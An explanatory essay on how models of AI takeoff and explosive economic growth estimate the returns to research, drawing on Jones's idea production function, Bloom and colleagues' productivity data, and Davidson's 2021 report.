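# How models of AI takeoff and explosive growth choose their estimates of the returns to research

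## How models turn research effort into technological progress

Models of AI takeoff and explosive growth are sets of equations that forecast how fast technology and the economy would advance if AI did much of the work that people do now, including research. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The people who build these models, mostly economists and AI forecasters, start from the equations that economists use to explain ordinary growth and then assume that machines take over some jobs. Some models produce a mild speed-up, while others produce a world economy that doubles every few years.

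Much of the spread in the models' results comes from one input, the returns to research. This measures how much technology improves in the long run when research effort increases. If the returns are high, a large new workforce of AI researchers makes discoveries at a growing pace, but if they are low, it uses up the easier discoveries and slows down. Every modeller has to pick a value, and the choice is easier to judge once you know the underlying equation.

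### Why ideas differ from other goods

Most goods serve one user at a time. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) compares computers with the code of a spreadsheet program. Giving a million office workers a computer each means building a million computers, but all million can use the same spreadsheet code once it is written. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Paul Romer built a theory of growth around this property in 1990 and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2018.

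Jones uses a factory to explain why this property matters so much. A firm that builds a second, identical factory with the same number of workers should double its output, and it can reuse the original design. Doubling the physical inputs is therefore enough to double output, and any improvement in the design raises output further. This means income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. An extra researcher can therefore raise everyone's income, while an extra autoworker just adds some cars.

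### The idea production function

Growth models need a rule for how fast new ideas arrive. The one that most of them use goes back to a 1995 paper by Jones, and economists call it the idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. In a model of a whole economy, it usually stands for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. In a model of AI software, it may stand for efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same performance. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers or research spending divided by a researcher's wage. θ (theta) is a constant that makes the units match and matters little in what follows.

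The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the growth rate of technology from 1% more research effort at a given moment. If ten teams pursue the same result, nine of them add little, and λ falls below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. It is the percentage by which the growth rate falls when technology is 1% more advanced and research effort is unchanged.

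Suppose a country has 100 researchers and a technology level of 1, and that λ is 0.5, β is 1 and θ is 0.002. The square root of 100 is 10, so technology grows by 0.002 × 10, or 2% a year. If the country quadruples its researchers to 400, the square root doubles and so does growth, to 4%. If it instead keeps 100 researchers, growth will have halved to 1% by the time technology reaches a level of 2, because each further percentage gain is harder to achieve. The country would then need 400 researchers to get back to 2%.

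So when technology doubles, research effort must quadruple to keep technology growing at the same rate. Modellers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research and write it as r. It is the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1% more research effort. Here r is 0.5, so each doubling of technology takes two doublings of effort.

Many papers write the equation for the absolute increase in A and use an exponent φ (phi) in place of β. In Jones's version β equals 1 − φ, but other papers give φ other meanings, so comparing values without converting them leads to errors. The case β = 0 is Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. Models with β above zero are called "semi-endogenous". In these, ideas get harder to find, and steady growth needs ever more research effort.

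### Reading r off two growth rates

Suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate year after year and that technology does too. Economists call a state in which every quantity in the model grows at a constant rate a balanced growth path. On such a path the left side of the equation is a fixed number, so the right side has to stay fixed as well. Each year the term S^λ rises by λ times the growth rate of S, and the term A^(−β) falls by β times the growth rate of A. The two must cancel:

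λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

Divide by β and the result is

growth of A = r × growth of S

In the invented country, if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 2% a year. If technology grows faster than that, new ideas become harder to find faster than research effort rises, and progress slows until growth returns to 2%. Jones sees this result as central to the semi-endogenous view. If researchers are a constant share of the population, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, and more research spending raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

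Researchers can also use the formula to estimate r, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still proposes this calculation for AI companies.

The division gives only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. A second country could have λ = 1, β = 2 and θ = 0.0002. Its r would also be 0.5, and if its researchers also grew by 4% a year from 100, its technology would follow the same path as the first country's, so no amount of such data could distinguish the two. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, restate the problem in statistical terms. When both series grow exponentially, their logarithms are perfectly correlated, and a regression can recover only the ratio. Real series are less regular, but by Erdil and colleagues' rule of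 thumb, if the correlation is 0.9, a hundred years of data are worth only about nineteen for estimating λ and β separately. Modellers often assume a value for λ, which does no harm while effort stays on its trend but affects how quickly a model predicts that a sudden surge of AI research would speed up technological progress.

The formula also assumes a steady state. If the first country kept 100 researchers for fifty years, its technology would still double, but its research effort would not grow, so dividing by that zero growth rate would give an infinite r. Smaller errors of this kind occur in practice. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues found that the simple ratio was almost three times as high as the estimate from a full statistical fit.

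### When the technology does the research

Up to here people have done the research, and their number has come from outside the equation. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do every task in AI research, running on a fixed stock of computer chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. Research effort S then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes, with the constants folded into θ,

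growth rate of A = θ · A^λ · A^(−β) = θ · A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1.

Eth and Davidson make the same point with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers. The same chips can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

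| Papers for the first three doublings | Months for each doubling | r | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, so evidence that they do cannot by itself rule out acceleration. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. The value of λ affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's work, gives a formula in which each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, that factor is 1 for any λ.

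Some economics papers state a much stricter condition for runaway progress, that β must be below zero. This condition applies when the number of human researchers is constant. S then does not respond to A, so growth can speed up only if past discoveries make the next percentage gain easier, which is what a negative β means. With artificial researchers, S grows as the technology improves, so β only needs to be smaller than λ.

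The threshold for r also depends on whether other inputs can grow. In the AI example the chips were fixed. Erdil and colleagues instead model an economy that reinvests its output in capital and uses capital to do research. Let α (alpha) be the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital. Output then grows at the rate of technology plus α times the growth rate of capital. On a balanced path, capital grows as fast as output, and technology grows r times as fast as capital. These conditions can all hold only if r + α = 1. If the sum is greater than 1, growth accelerates. With an α of 0.4, growth accelerates once r exceeds 0.6, whereas software progress on fixed chips would fade at an r just over 0.6.

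The value of r can also change over time. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall as software nears the limit that hardware sets. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on some part of the work that AI does not help with.

### Two meanings of "explosive"

"Explosive" has two meanings in the literature. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses it for a speed of growth, with gross world product (the output of the whole world economy) growing by more than 30% a year. That is about ten times the recent rate and would double the world economy in under three years.

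Other authors use the term for a pattern of growth. If r stays above 1 in the self-improving case, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the bottom row of the table, all the doublings are complete after eight months. A clearer name for this is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and output in the model reaches infinity on a definite date. David Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve of this kind to world output since 10,000 BCE, and its extension reaches infinity by 2047. Output can't be infinite, so the date is better read as a sign that the equation must stop holding before then.

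An economy that grew by a steady 35% a year would be explosive in Davidson's sense but not hyperbolic. World growth, by contrast, followed a nearly hyperbolic pattern without ever coming close to 30% a year, rising from 0.03% around 5000 BCE to 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could improve faster and faster at optimising algorithms while its usefulness for most other work, and so economic output, lagged well behind.

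### Where modellers find r

Modellers can choose from three kinds of data. Many use data for a whole economy, usually the United States, and estimate r, the returns to research, by dividing the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) by the growth of research effort. These records are long, and the result covers every kind of technology. But ideas cross borders, and Jones remarks that growth in Luxembourg and Singapore does not depend only on what their own researchers invent. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of a large country. TFP growth is also calculated as the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain, so any mistake in measuring them affects the estimate of r.

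Data from a single sector, such as computer chips or AI software, match the feedback loop in takeoff models more closely. Progress in a sector is often easier to measure too, as with the number of transistors on a chip, but research effort is hard to measure. For a chess program, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one, which gives a lower r. Sometimes no sensible count exists. Erdil and colleagues quote a group of economists who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because the relevant research ranged from electric generators to LEDs.

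The remaining option is to use very long-run history. In the account Davidson favours, for most of the past 10,000 years more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop works like that of the self-improving software, with people in place of the copies. How sharply growth rose over the millennia is therefore evidence about the returns to research. But the early figures are rough, and the loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Over the last 150 years, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate. Davidson gives this period more weight in near-term forecasts, and gives the older data more weight as the forecast horizon lengthens.

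## The economy-wide estimate most models start from

Modellers who use an economy-wide estimate of the returns to research usually base it on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper tested an assumption behind many growth models, that a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. It used data for the United States from 1930 to 2015 and for several narrower fields, from corn to computer chips. In nearly every case, maintaining the same rate of progress took more and more researchers. For the whole economy, the paper's figures give an r of about 0.32, which means that 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a third of 1%.

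### Measuring effort and its yield

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues start with US investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products, which include research and development, software, and original works such as films and books. They divide this by the average income of men with a college degree. The result is roughly the number of graduates that the spending could have hired, so if budgets and salaries both double, effort stays the same. By this measure, US research effort rose 23-fold over the period, or 4.3% a year. Their online appendix (2019) lists the data sources.

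They measure the yield as TFP growth, averaged by decade, and divide it by effort to get what they call research productivity. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year, halving about every 13 years. Growth in effort accounts for 4.3 points of that yearly fall, and slowing TFP growth accounts for the other 0.8.

To estimate β, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which means that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. β is then the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1%. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year on average while TFP grew by about 1.65%, so β is 5.1 divided by 1.65, or 3.1. r is λ divided by β, or 0.32.

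Multiplying 0.32 by the 4.3% growth in effort gives TFP growth of about 1.4% a year. That is a little below the actual average of 1.65%, because TFP growth was higher at the start of the period than at the end. Growth would settle at about 1.4% if effort kept growing at the same rate. A modeller who treats the whole period as a balanced growth path and divides 1.65 by 4.3 gets an r of 0.38 from the same data.

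### Corn, cotton and computer chips

For computer chips, the measure of technology is the number of transistors on a chip, which has grown by about 35% a year since 1971. Doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. But the number of transistors grew more than twenty times as fast as TFP, so β is only 0.2 (6.8 divided by 35) and r is about 5.

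| Field | Years | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Computer chips, transistor count | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Semiconductor industry, TFP | 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Agriculture, US research | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Agriculture, world research | 1980–2010 | 5.5% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 9.9% or 6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.14 or 0.22 |
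| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3% or 4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 | 0.16 or 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6.1% or 3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.15 or 0.27 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 3.4%, or a rise of 1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | 0.40 or undefined |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | none | none |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Each crop has two figures because Bloom and colleagues first counted research on seeds alone, then added research on protecting crops from pests and weeds. The choice changes r by half or more. For cotton it reverses the result, since research productivity rose on the wider count. The row for drugs has no β because Bloom and colleagues counted the new medicines regulators approved each year, which is not a level of technology that grows by some percentage.

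The two rows for semiconductors describe the same industry, but r is twice as high when progress is measured by transistor count as when it is measured by TFP. Doubling the transistors on a chip does not double what people can do with it. A model that takes an r of 5 from the transistor count therefore also needs an estimate of what a doubling of transistors is worth to the economy.

An OECD review finds that the debate over the paper centers on the choice of yardstick. Bloom and colleagues ask whether a fixed team can keep up the same percentage gain each year, but one could instead ask whether it can keep adding the same absolute amount, such as one more bushel of corn per acre. In the idea production function with λ at 1, a fixed team does this when β is exactly 1, and its percentage gain then shrinks only because the base has grown. Even by this less demanding test, ideas are getting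 harder to find across the whole economy, because with a β of 3.1 a fixed team adds less than a quarter as much TFP, in absolute terms, after each doubling of TFP. In chips, a fixed team adds more transistors every year than the year before, so by the same test ideas there have become easier to find. The value of r is the same under either test.

### How far the estimate could move

Several of the inputs behind 0.32 are open to doubt. β equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, plus the yearly slowdown in TFP growth, all divided by TFP growth. With the published figures, that is (4.3 + 0.8) ÷ 1.65. Bloom and colleagues calculated the two rows on pay in the next table, and the remaining rows use the same formula with altered figures.

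| Change to the inputs | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Skilled pay rose 1 point a year faster than the data show | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| GDP per person replaces skilled pay | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| λ is 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| True TFP growth was half a point higher every year | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Half a point of yearly TFP growth had nothing to do with research | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| The share of research aimed at TFP halved over the period | 2.5 | 0.40 |

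The choice of λ has little effect on r, the ratio of λ to β. If λ is only 0.5, the growth of effort explains less progress at each moment, so the estimate of β is lower too. Keeping β at 3.1 while lowering λ to 0.5 is a mistake, because it gives an r of 0.16, a little over half of what the data support.

Problems with TFP can make the estimate of r too low or too high. Statisticians find it hard to value improvements in products, and if they miss some, true growth was higher and so is r. But TFP also rises when, for example, workers move from farms to more productive jobs in towns. If the formula counts such gains as the result of research, the estimate of r is too high. An error that grew over time might have created the measured slowdown, though removing the slowdown entirely only brings r to 0.38.

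Much research isn't meant to raise TFP. Governments pay for weapons and space probes, drug companies pay for medicines that lengthen lives without raising measured output, and the spending series includes films. Such research affects the estimate of r only if its share of the total changes, because the formula uses only the growth rate of effort. The series also misses informal invention. If more inventors worked in small workshops without a research budget in the 1930s than do now, the series overstates how much effort has grown, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

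Counting researchers more broadly doesn't support a higher r. The number of researchers in OECD countries has risen 3.4-fold since 1981, and Bloom and colleagues found that with such measures the decline in research productivity would be at least as large. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and also found a decline.

### Less able recruits

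Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the people best suited to research tend to go into it first, so the average ability of researchers has fallen as research has taken a growing share of the workforce. If so, headcounts overstate how much research effort has grown, and part of the fall in research productivity comes from this decline in average ability.

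Ekerdt and Wu (2026) give two pieces of evidence in an appendix to that paper. They compared the aptitude scores of Americans in two long-running surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey scored lower, while other workers' scores did not shift in the same way. They also compared inventors by the decade of their first patent. Those who started in the 2010s received around 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu point out that less experience could explain some of this gap, especially if newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute.

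If researchers' average ability had fallen by 1% a year, effort would have grown by 3.3% a year, and r would be 0.40. The row on faster-rising pay gives the same result, and Bloom and colleagues ran that check for a related reason. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, in which case average graduate pay would understate how fast pay rose for a given level of talent.

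The correction matters more for AI than for people. An expanding human research workforce has to take on weaker recruits, but every copy of an AI system has the same ability. A model of automated research therefore needs the higher, corrected r. For human researchers, Ekerdt and Wu expect the selection effect to be temporary, and in their model it leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.

### What it would take to reach the thresholds

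Self-improving software on a fixed stock of chips speeds up only if r is above 1. For the economy-wide figure to reach that level, about 3.5 of the 5.1 points in the yearly fall of research productivity would have to come from something other than harder ideas. An economy that reinvests in capital, with an α of 0.4, needs an r of only 0.6, so only 2.4 points would have to come from other causes. Less able recruits might explain part of the fall. Trammell (2025), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, lists two more possible causes from other writers. Researchers may spend a growing share of their time competing for existing profits, or red tape may have made them much less productive. If either problem kept getting worse, artificial researchers would face it too, so blaming it for the past fall would not imply much faster progress from them.

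Ideas may also be as easy to find as ever but lead to less growth. As the magazine Asterisk explains in *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, Bloom and colleagues infer research productivity from growth and the number of researchers, so anything that weakens the link between an invention and its effect on output looks like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) looked at firms' patents instead. They found that patents per unit of research input have risen on average, and that firms with faster patent growth still have faster productivity growth, but that the growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined.

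Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because firms can file more of them without inventing more. But if Fort and colleagues are right, 0.32 still describes how research effort has turned into TFP, and the difficulty lies in turning inventions into growth. Artificial researchers would then speed up invention more than growth.

### When research spreads over more products

A rival school of growth theory explains the same aggregate data without assuming that ideas get harder to find. Suppose that 100 researchers work on ten products, and that each product gets 2% better every year. The population then grows tenfold, so that 1,000 researchers work on 100 products. Each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2% a year. Bloom and colleagues' formula would show research productivity falling by a factor of ten, although improving each product is no harder than before.

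Economists call these second-wave endogenous growth models, and several appeared around 1998. In them, the number of products rises with the population because an entrepreneur needs a monopoly on something new to recover the cost of developing it. A larger population is richer because it has a wider variety of products, which people value, but its growth rate does not keep rising. Unlike in the semi-endogenous models, growth continues even if the population stops growing.

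Bloom and colleagues collected data on individual products and firms partly to test this account. If it were right, a constant research effort on corn would keep corn yields rising at a constant percentage rate, but it does not. Of the 469 listed companies they followed over three decades, only 4.3% had roughly constant research productivity. It rose in 11.9% and fell in the rest.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, accept the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find but reject the conclusion drawn from it. In their model, established firms improve existing products until the possibilities run out, and new firms then introduce products with fresh room for improvement. For example, makers refined film cameras for decades, and when little was left to improve, digital cameras allowed new improvements in sensors and software. Ideas get harder to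 find within every product line, but the economy keeps growing at a constant rate. In their calibration to US data, a fall in population growth from 1% a year to zero lowers long-run growth in income per person from 2% to 1.78%.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that new products start at a quality proportional to the average of existing ones, so they benefit from all earlier progress. Aghion and colleagues note that the model would become semi-endogenous again if new products started at a fixed quality instead. The second is that the cost of introducing a product rises with the economy's productivity, so that the number of products keeps pace with the population.

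Trammell agrees that Bloom and colleagues did not settle the matter, but he has a different objection. *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*, his paper summarised in the 2025 article, points out that in nearly all second-wave models, a constant number of researchers per product produces steady exponential growth. Moving the same researchers onto fewer products would therefore make those products improve faster, and cutting the range again would speed them up further. These models also assume that enough of the remaining products can make up for the missing ones. Taken literally, they imply that an economy could reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time if it shrank its range of products quickly enough.

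Trammell argues that concentrating research would be enormously valuable even though no real economy could shrink its range of products without limit or move its researchers instantly, and that any country or large firm could have tried it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, a 2026 working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a one-off hundredfold rise in living standards. It is hard to believe that everyone has overlooked a gain of that size.

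Trammell sees two ways to keep the second-wave account, with very different consequences for automated research. One is to assume that extra researchers on a single product soon become almost useless. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If efficiency can rise by at most 2% a year, and robots that build more robots initially increase their number by 10% a year, that growth rate would take about 35 years to reach 20%. Growth would keep accelerating but would never become infinite in finite time, whereas in a semi-endogenous model it does once enough research is automated. The 2026 working paper calls the assumption of such severe diminishing returns "empirically questionable".

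The other way is to accept that the economy has wasted most of its research on needless variety. Automated researchers could then bring about extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible. Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in research productivity, and he worries that forecasters of AI's effects have relied too heavily on semi-endogenous models.

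## Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth

Tom Davidson wrote his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. He estimated the chance of explosive growth before 2100 at above 10%. This combines a chance of over 30% that AI able to replace human workers arrives in time with a chance of over a third that annual growth then reaches 30%. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would take about 50 years to double.

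Davidson drew on growth models covering 12,000 years of world output and on semi-endogenous models, which economists built to explain twentieth-century growth. The two kinds give very different values for β, the speed at which ideas get harder to find. The choice of β hardly affects his conclusion if AI can do all the work in factories as well as laboratories, but it determines the result if AI automates only research.

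### Twelve thousand years of world output

The long-run figures come from David Roodman's 2020 model. In it, output depends on technology, capital, labour and land. Society invests a fixed share of its output in each of the first three, while the amount of land stays the same. The model adds machines to the feedback loop between output, people and ideas that makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger.

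Roodman fitted this to a single series, world output at scattered dates since 10,000 BCE. Such a series can show how much faster the economy grows each time it doubles in size, but not how much of the speed-up came from more people, more machines or easier research. To estimate the returns to research, a modeller has to assume how much labour, capital and land each contribute and attribute the rest to ideas.

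Roodman's estimate also has to be converted before it can be compared with others. He measures research effort by the output spent on it, which already rises with technology, whereas Bloom and colleagues count the researchers that the spending could hire. On their measure, Roodman's estimate is a β of −0.2. The next table compares it with two other estimates and shows what each would imply if people, machines and ideas all grew with output and land's share in production were 0.1, Davidson's figure.

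| Data | β | Rise in the growth rate when output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | −0.2 | 45% |
| World output since 1000 CE | 1.3 | 19% |
| US research and TFP since 1930 | 3.1 | 9% |

The first two rows use the same method and differ only in where the data start, but that changes whether past discoveries make the next percentage gain easier or harder. Charles Jones's 2001 estimate, from 10,000 years of population and income figures, is 0.5, between the two. Davidson suspects that estimates from the longest series may count one-off improvements, such as better institutions for business innovation, as results of research.

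Davidson thinks the early figures are so rough that world growth may have been about constant between 5000 BCE and 1600 CE. If it was, a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution would explain the data as well as a feedback loop does. In favour of the loop, he cites a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. The regions' ranking by population at that time matches their ranking by technology in 1500.

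Roodman's forecasts vary much less than his estimate of β. When he moved every data point to the top or bottom of its plausible range, the median date for 30% growth shifted by less than five years. When Davidson refitted the model to shorter series, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% if the data began in 1300 or earlier, but not if they began in 1600.

### Why the fit fails after about 1880

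Roodman's model omits the fall in birth rates that broke the feedback loop. Its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, while the actual rate was about 3%. World output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier data. French income per person was below the model's median prediction in every observation after 1870.

None of these misses is extreme, but they are all in the same direction. The world total understates the problem because poor countries have been catching up. Davidson roughly estimates that the break from the accelerating trend is two to three times as large in the leading economies as in the world as a whole.

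The fall in birth rates explains why the population loop stopped, but it doesn't make a β of −0.2 consistent with steady growth. If population follows its own path and capital supplies 40% of the inputs to both production and research, growth still accelerates when β is below 0.67, because each advance helps to fund enough new machines to bring the next one sooner. Roodman's β is well below 0.67, so his fit implies accelerating growth even without the population loop. Davidson takes the steady growth of the leading economies as strong evidence against so low a β in modern conditions. The values of 1.3 and 3.1 are both consistent with that steady growth.

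Davidson also built a variant of the model that ties growth in each period to growth in the one before, so that its forecasts start from today's growth rate. This change moved the median year for the start of explosive growth from 2043 to 2082 and widened the 80% range from 2034–2065 to 2035–2870. Giving less weight to ancient data moved the median to about 2090.

### Why he gave 75% to the semi-endogenous account

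Davidson put about 75% probability on semi-endogenous models as the explanation of recent steady growth, mainly because they need to assume so little. Romer's model needs β to be exactly zero, and any departure makes growth either fade away or turn hyperbolic. β depends on two opposing effects, since researchers use up the easier discoveries but also gain better tools. Davidson sees no reason why these should cancel exactly. The economist Robert Solow criticised a similar model for relying on such a coincidence.

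Second-wave models keep that assumption and also assume that the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. Semi-endogenous models need only a research workforce that grows exponentially, as it roughly did in the twentieth century.

The strongest competing model Davidson found was Pietro Peretto's from 2020, in which new firms appear at just the rate needed to keep growth steady. Davidson doubts it for two reasons. If a government banned new firms, output in the model would become infinite in finite time, much like the result Trammell finds implausible in second-wave models. Peretto also confirmed to him in correspondence that growth would not be exponential if a firm's fixed costs rose with the 0.9 power of its technology instead of in proportion to it.

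The historical evidence for the semi-endogenous account is weaker than the theoretical case. Population growth slowed during the twentieth century, but income growth barely did. Other changes may have hidden the effect of slower population growth. One estimate Davidson cites attributes 58% of US growth since 1950 to the rising share of workers in research and another 20% to better education. Neither can rise forever, so he expects growth to slow if people continue to do the research. He gave a 20% to 25% probability to some mechanism he could not identify keeping growth steady until 2100.

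### The answer to diminishing returns

One objection Davidson considers is "Won't diminishing marginal returns to R&D prevent explosive growth?" He accepts Bloom and colleagues' estimate that β is 3.1, but argues that growth can still accelerate if output can buy more workers. In Roodman's model with a land share of 0.1, growth accelerates for any β below 9 if labour grows with output. If population follows its own path, growth is steady for any β above 0.67. Between those two values, whether growth accelerates depends on whether labour grows with output. Davidson concludes that falling birth rates ended the past acceleration, and that AI workers could restart it. He adds that research might also become easier again, since the supply of good ideas may be uneven over time.

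A stronger version of the objection comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. As Davidson describes it, machines in one of their models do all the research, but people still make all the goods. Output is A times the number of workers, so extra machines help only by producing ideas. Growth accelerates if β is below 1 and slows if it is above, so with a β of 3.1 growth would slow even if research were fully automated.

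Davidson makes three replies. First, growth would still surge for a time while research was being automated. Second, AI that could do all research could also work out how to automate the production of goods. He finds this reply the most convincing. Third, β may be much lower in the fields that determine how cheaply people can build more AI. He quotes estimates of 0.2 for computer chips, from Bloom and colleagues, and 0.15 for machine-learning software, from data collected by Tamay Besiroglu. With λ at 1, the software figure means an r of nearly 7. The number of AI systems could then grow ever faster and speed up progress everywhere else, even with an economy-wide β of 3.1.

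That last reply depends entirely on the sector estimates. Davidson uses them to argue that a high economy-wide β can't settle the matter by itself, but he doesn't claim that they prove the reply.

### What happens if machines do everything

Suppose now that machines can do every job, so that output is technology times the stock of machines:

Y = A · K

Society saves a fraction s of output, Y, and uses it to build machines, K. Ignoring wear and tear, K grows at a rate of s · Y/K, which equals s · A. In today's economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many people to use them. In this model, machines also do the labour, so their returns don't diminish, and any rise in A permanently raises the growth rate of K.

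Let a fixed share of the machines do research. Effort is then proportional to K, and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = θ · K^λ · A^(−β)

Steady growth is impossible in this economy. K can grow at a constant rate only if A is constant, but the growing number of machine researchers raises A by r% for every 1% rise in K. For any r above zero, better technology makes capital grow faster, which makes research effort grow faster and improves technology further. Growth is therefore hyperbolic for any finite β.

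The equations also say how long it takes. Let T be the time left until output becomes infinite. On a hyperbolic path A rises in proportion to 1/T, which makes its growth rate exactly 1/T. Capital grows at some multiple m of that rate, m/T, and K is proportional to 1/T^m. Put both into the research equation and the right-hand side is proportional to 1/T^(λm − β). The left-hand side is 1/T, so λm − β must equal 1, and

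m = (1 + β)/λ

Capital grows at a rate of m/T, where T is the time left, so T is m divided by the current growth rate of capital. If λ is 1, m is 4.1 for a β of 3.1 and 1.2 for a β of 0.2. With capital growing by 30% a year, the time left is about 14 years for the higher β and 4 years for the lower one. The higher β is more than fifteen times the lower, but the time left is only 3.4 times as long, because m equals 1/λ + 1/r and 1/λ doesn't depend on how fast ideas get harder to find.

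The ratio of 3.4 compares economies that have already settled into acceleration. An economy that starts with TFP growth of only 1% a year must first build up its research workforce, whatever its β. If its capital initially grows by 30% a year, it needs about 20 years with a β of 3.1 and about 12 with a β of 0.2.

The value of λ also matters. If λ is 0.5, Bloom and colleagues' data give a β of 1.8, and m rises from 4.1 to 5.6. When modellers take r from Bloom and colleagues' paper and choose λ for convenience, that choice therefore affects the length of the takeoff.

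Earlier work also predicts accelerating growth. Davidson extends the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones and finds that full automation of production makes growth accelerate for any value of β. He also describes a case of theirs in which machines make all the goods but technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. The growth rate then rises without limit but output never becomes infinite, so hyperbolic growth requires the research loop. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, analyses a model close to Davidson's.

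### Adding land

Real economies need things that nobody can build more of. Let land, or any other fixed factor, have a share μ (mu) in production, so that 1% more machines raises output by only 1 − μ per cent. Capital then grows at a rate proportional to A · K^(−μ). That rate increases only if A grows more than μ times as fast as K. In the long run A grows r times as fast as K, so growth accelerates if

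r > μ

This is the condition r + α > 1 from the account above of self-improving economies, with α = 1 − μ. It covers all the cases so far. Each row of the next table assumes that machines do all the research.

| Who makes the goods | α | r needed for acceleration | Result with r = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0 | above 1 | slows |
| People and machines, as now | 0.4 | above 0.6 | slows |
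| Machines, with a land share of 0.1 | 0.9 | above 0.1 | accelerates |
| Machines alone | 1 | above 0 | accelerates |

The economy-wide estimate is well above a land share of 0.1, as are all its corrected versions, the lowest of which is 0.21. Davidson's own condition is slightly stricter because land limits research as well as production in his model. With β rounded to 3, his condition is met for land shares up to 0.25.

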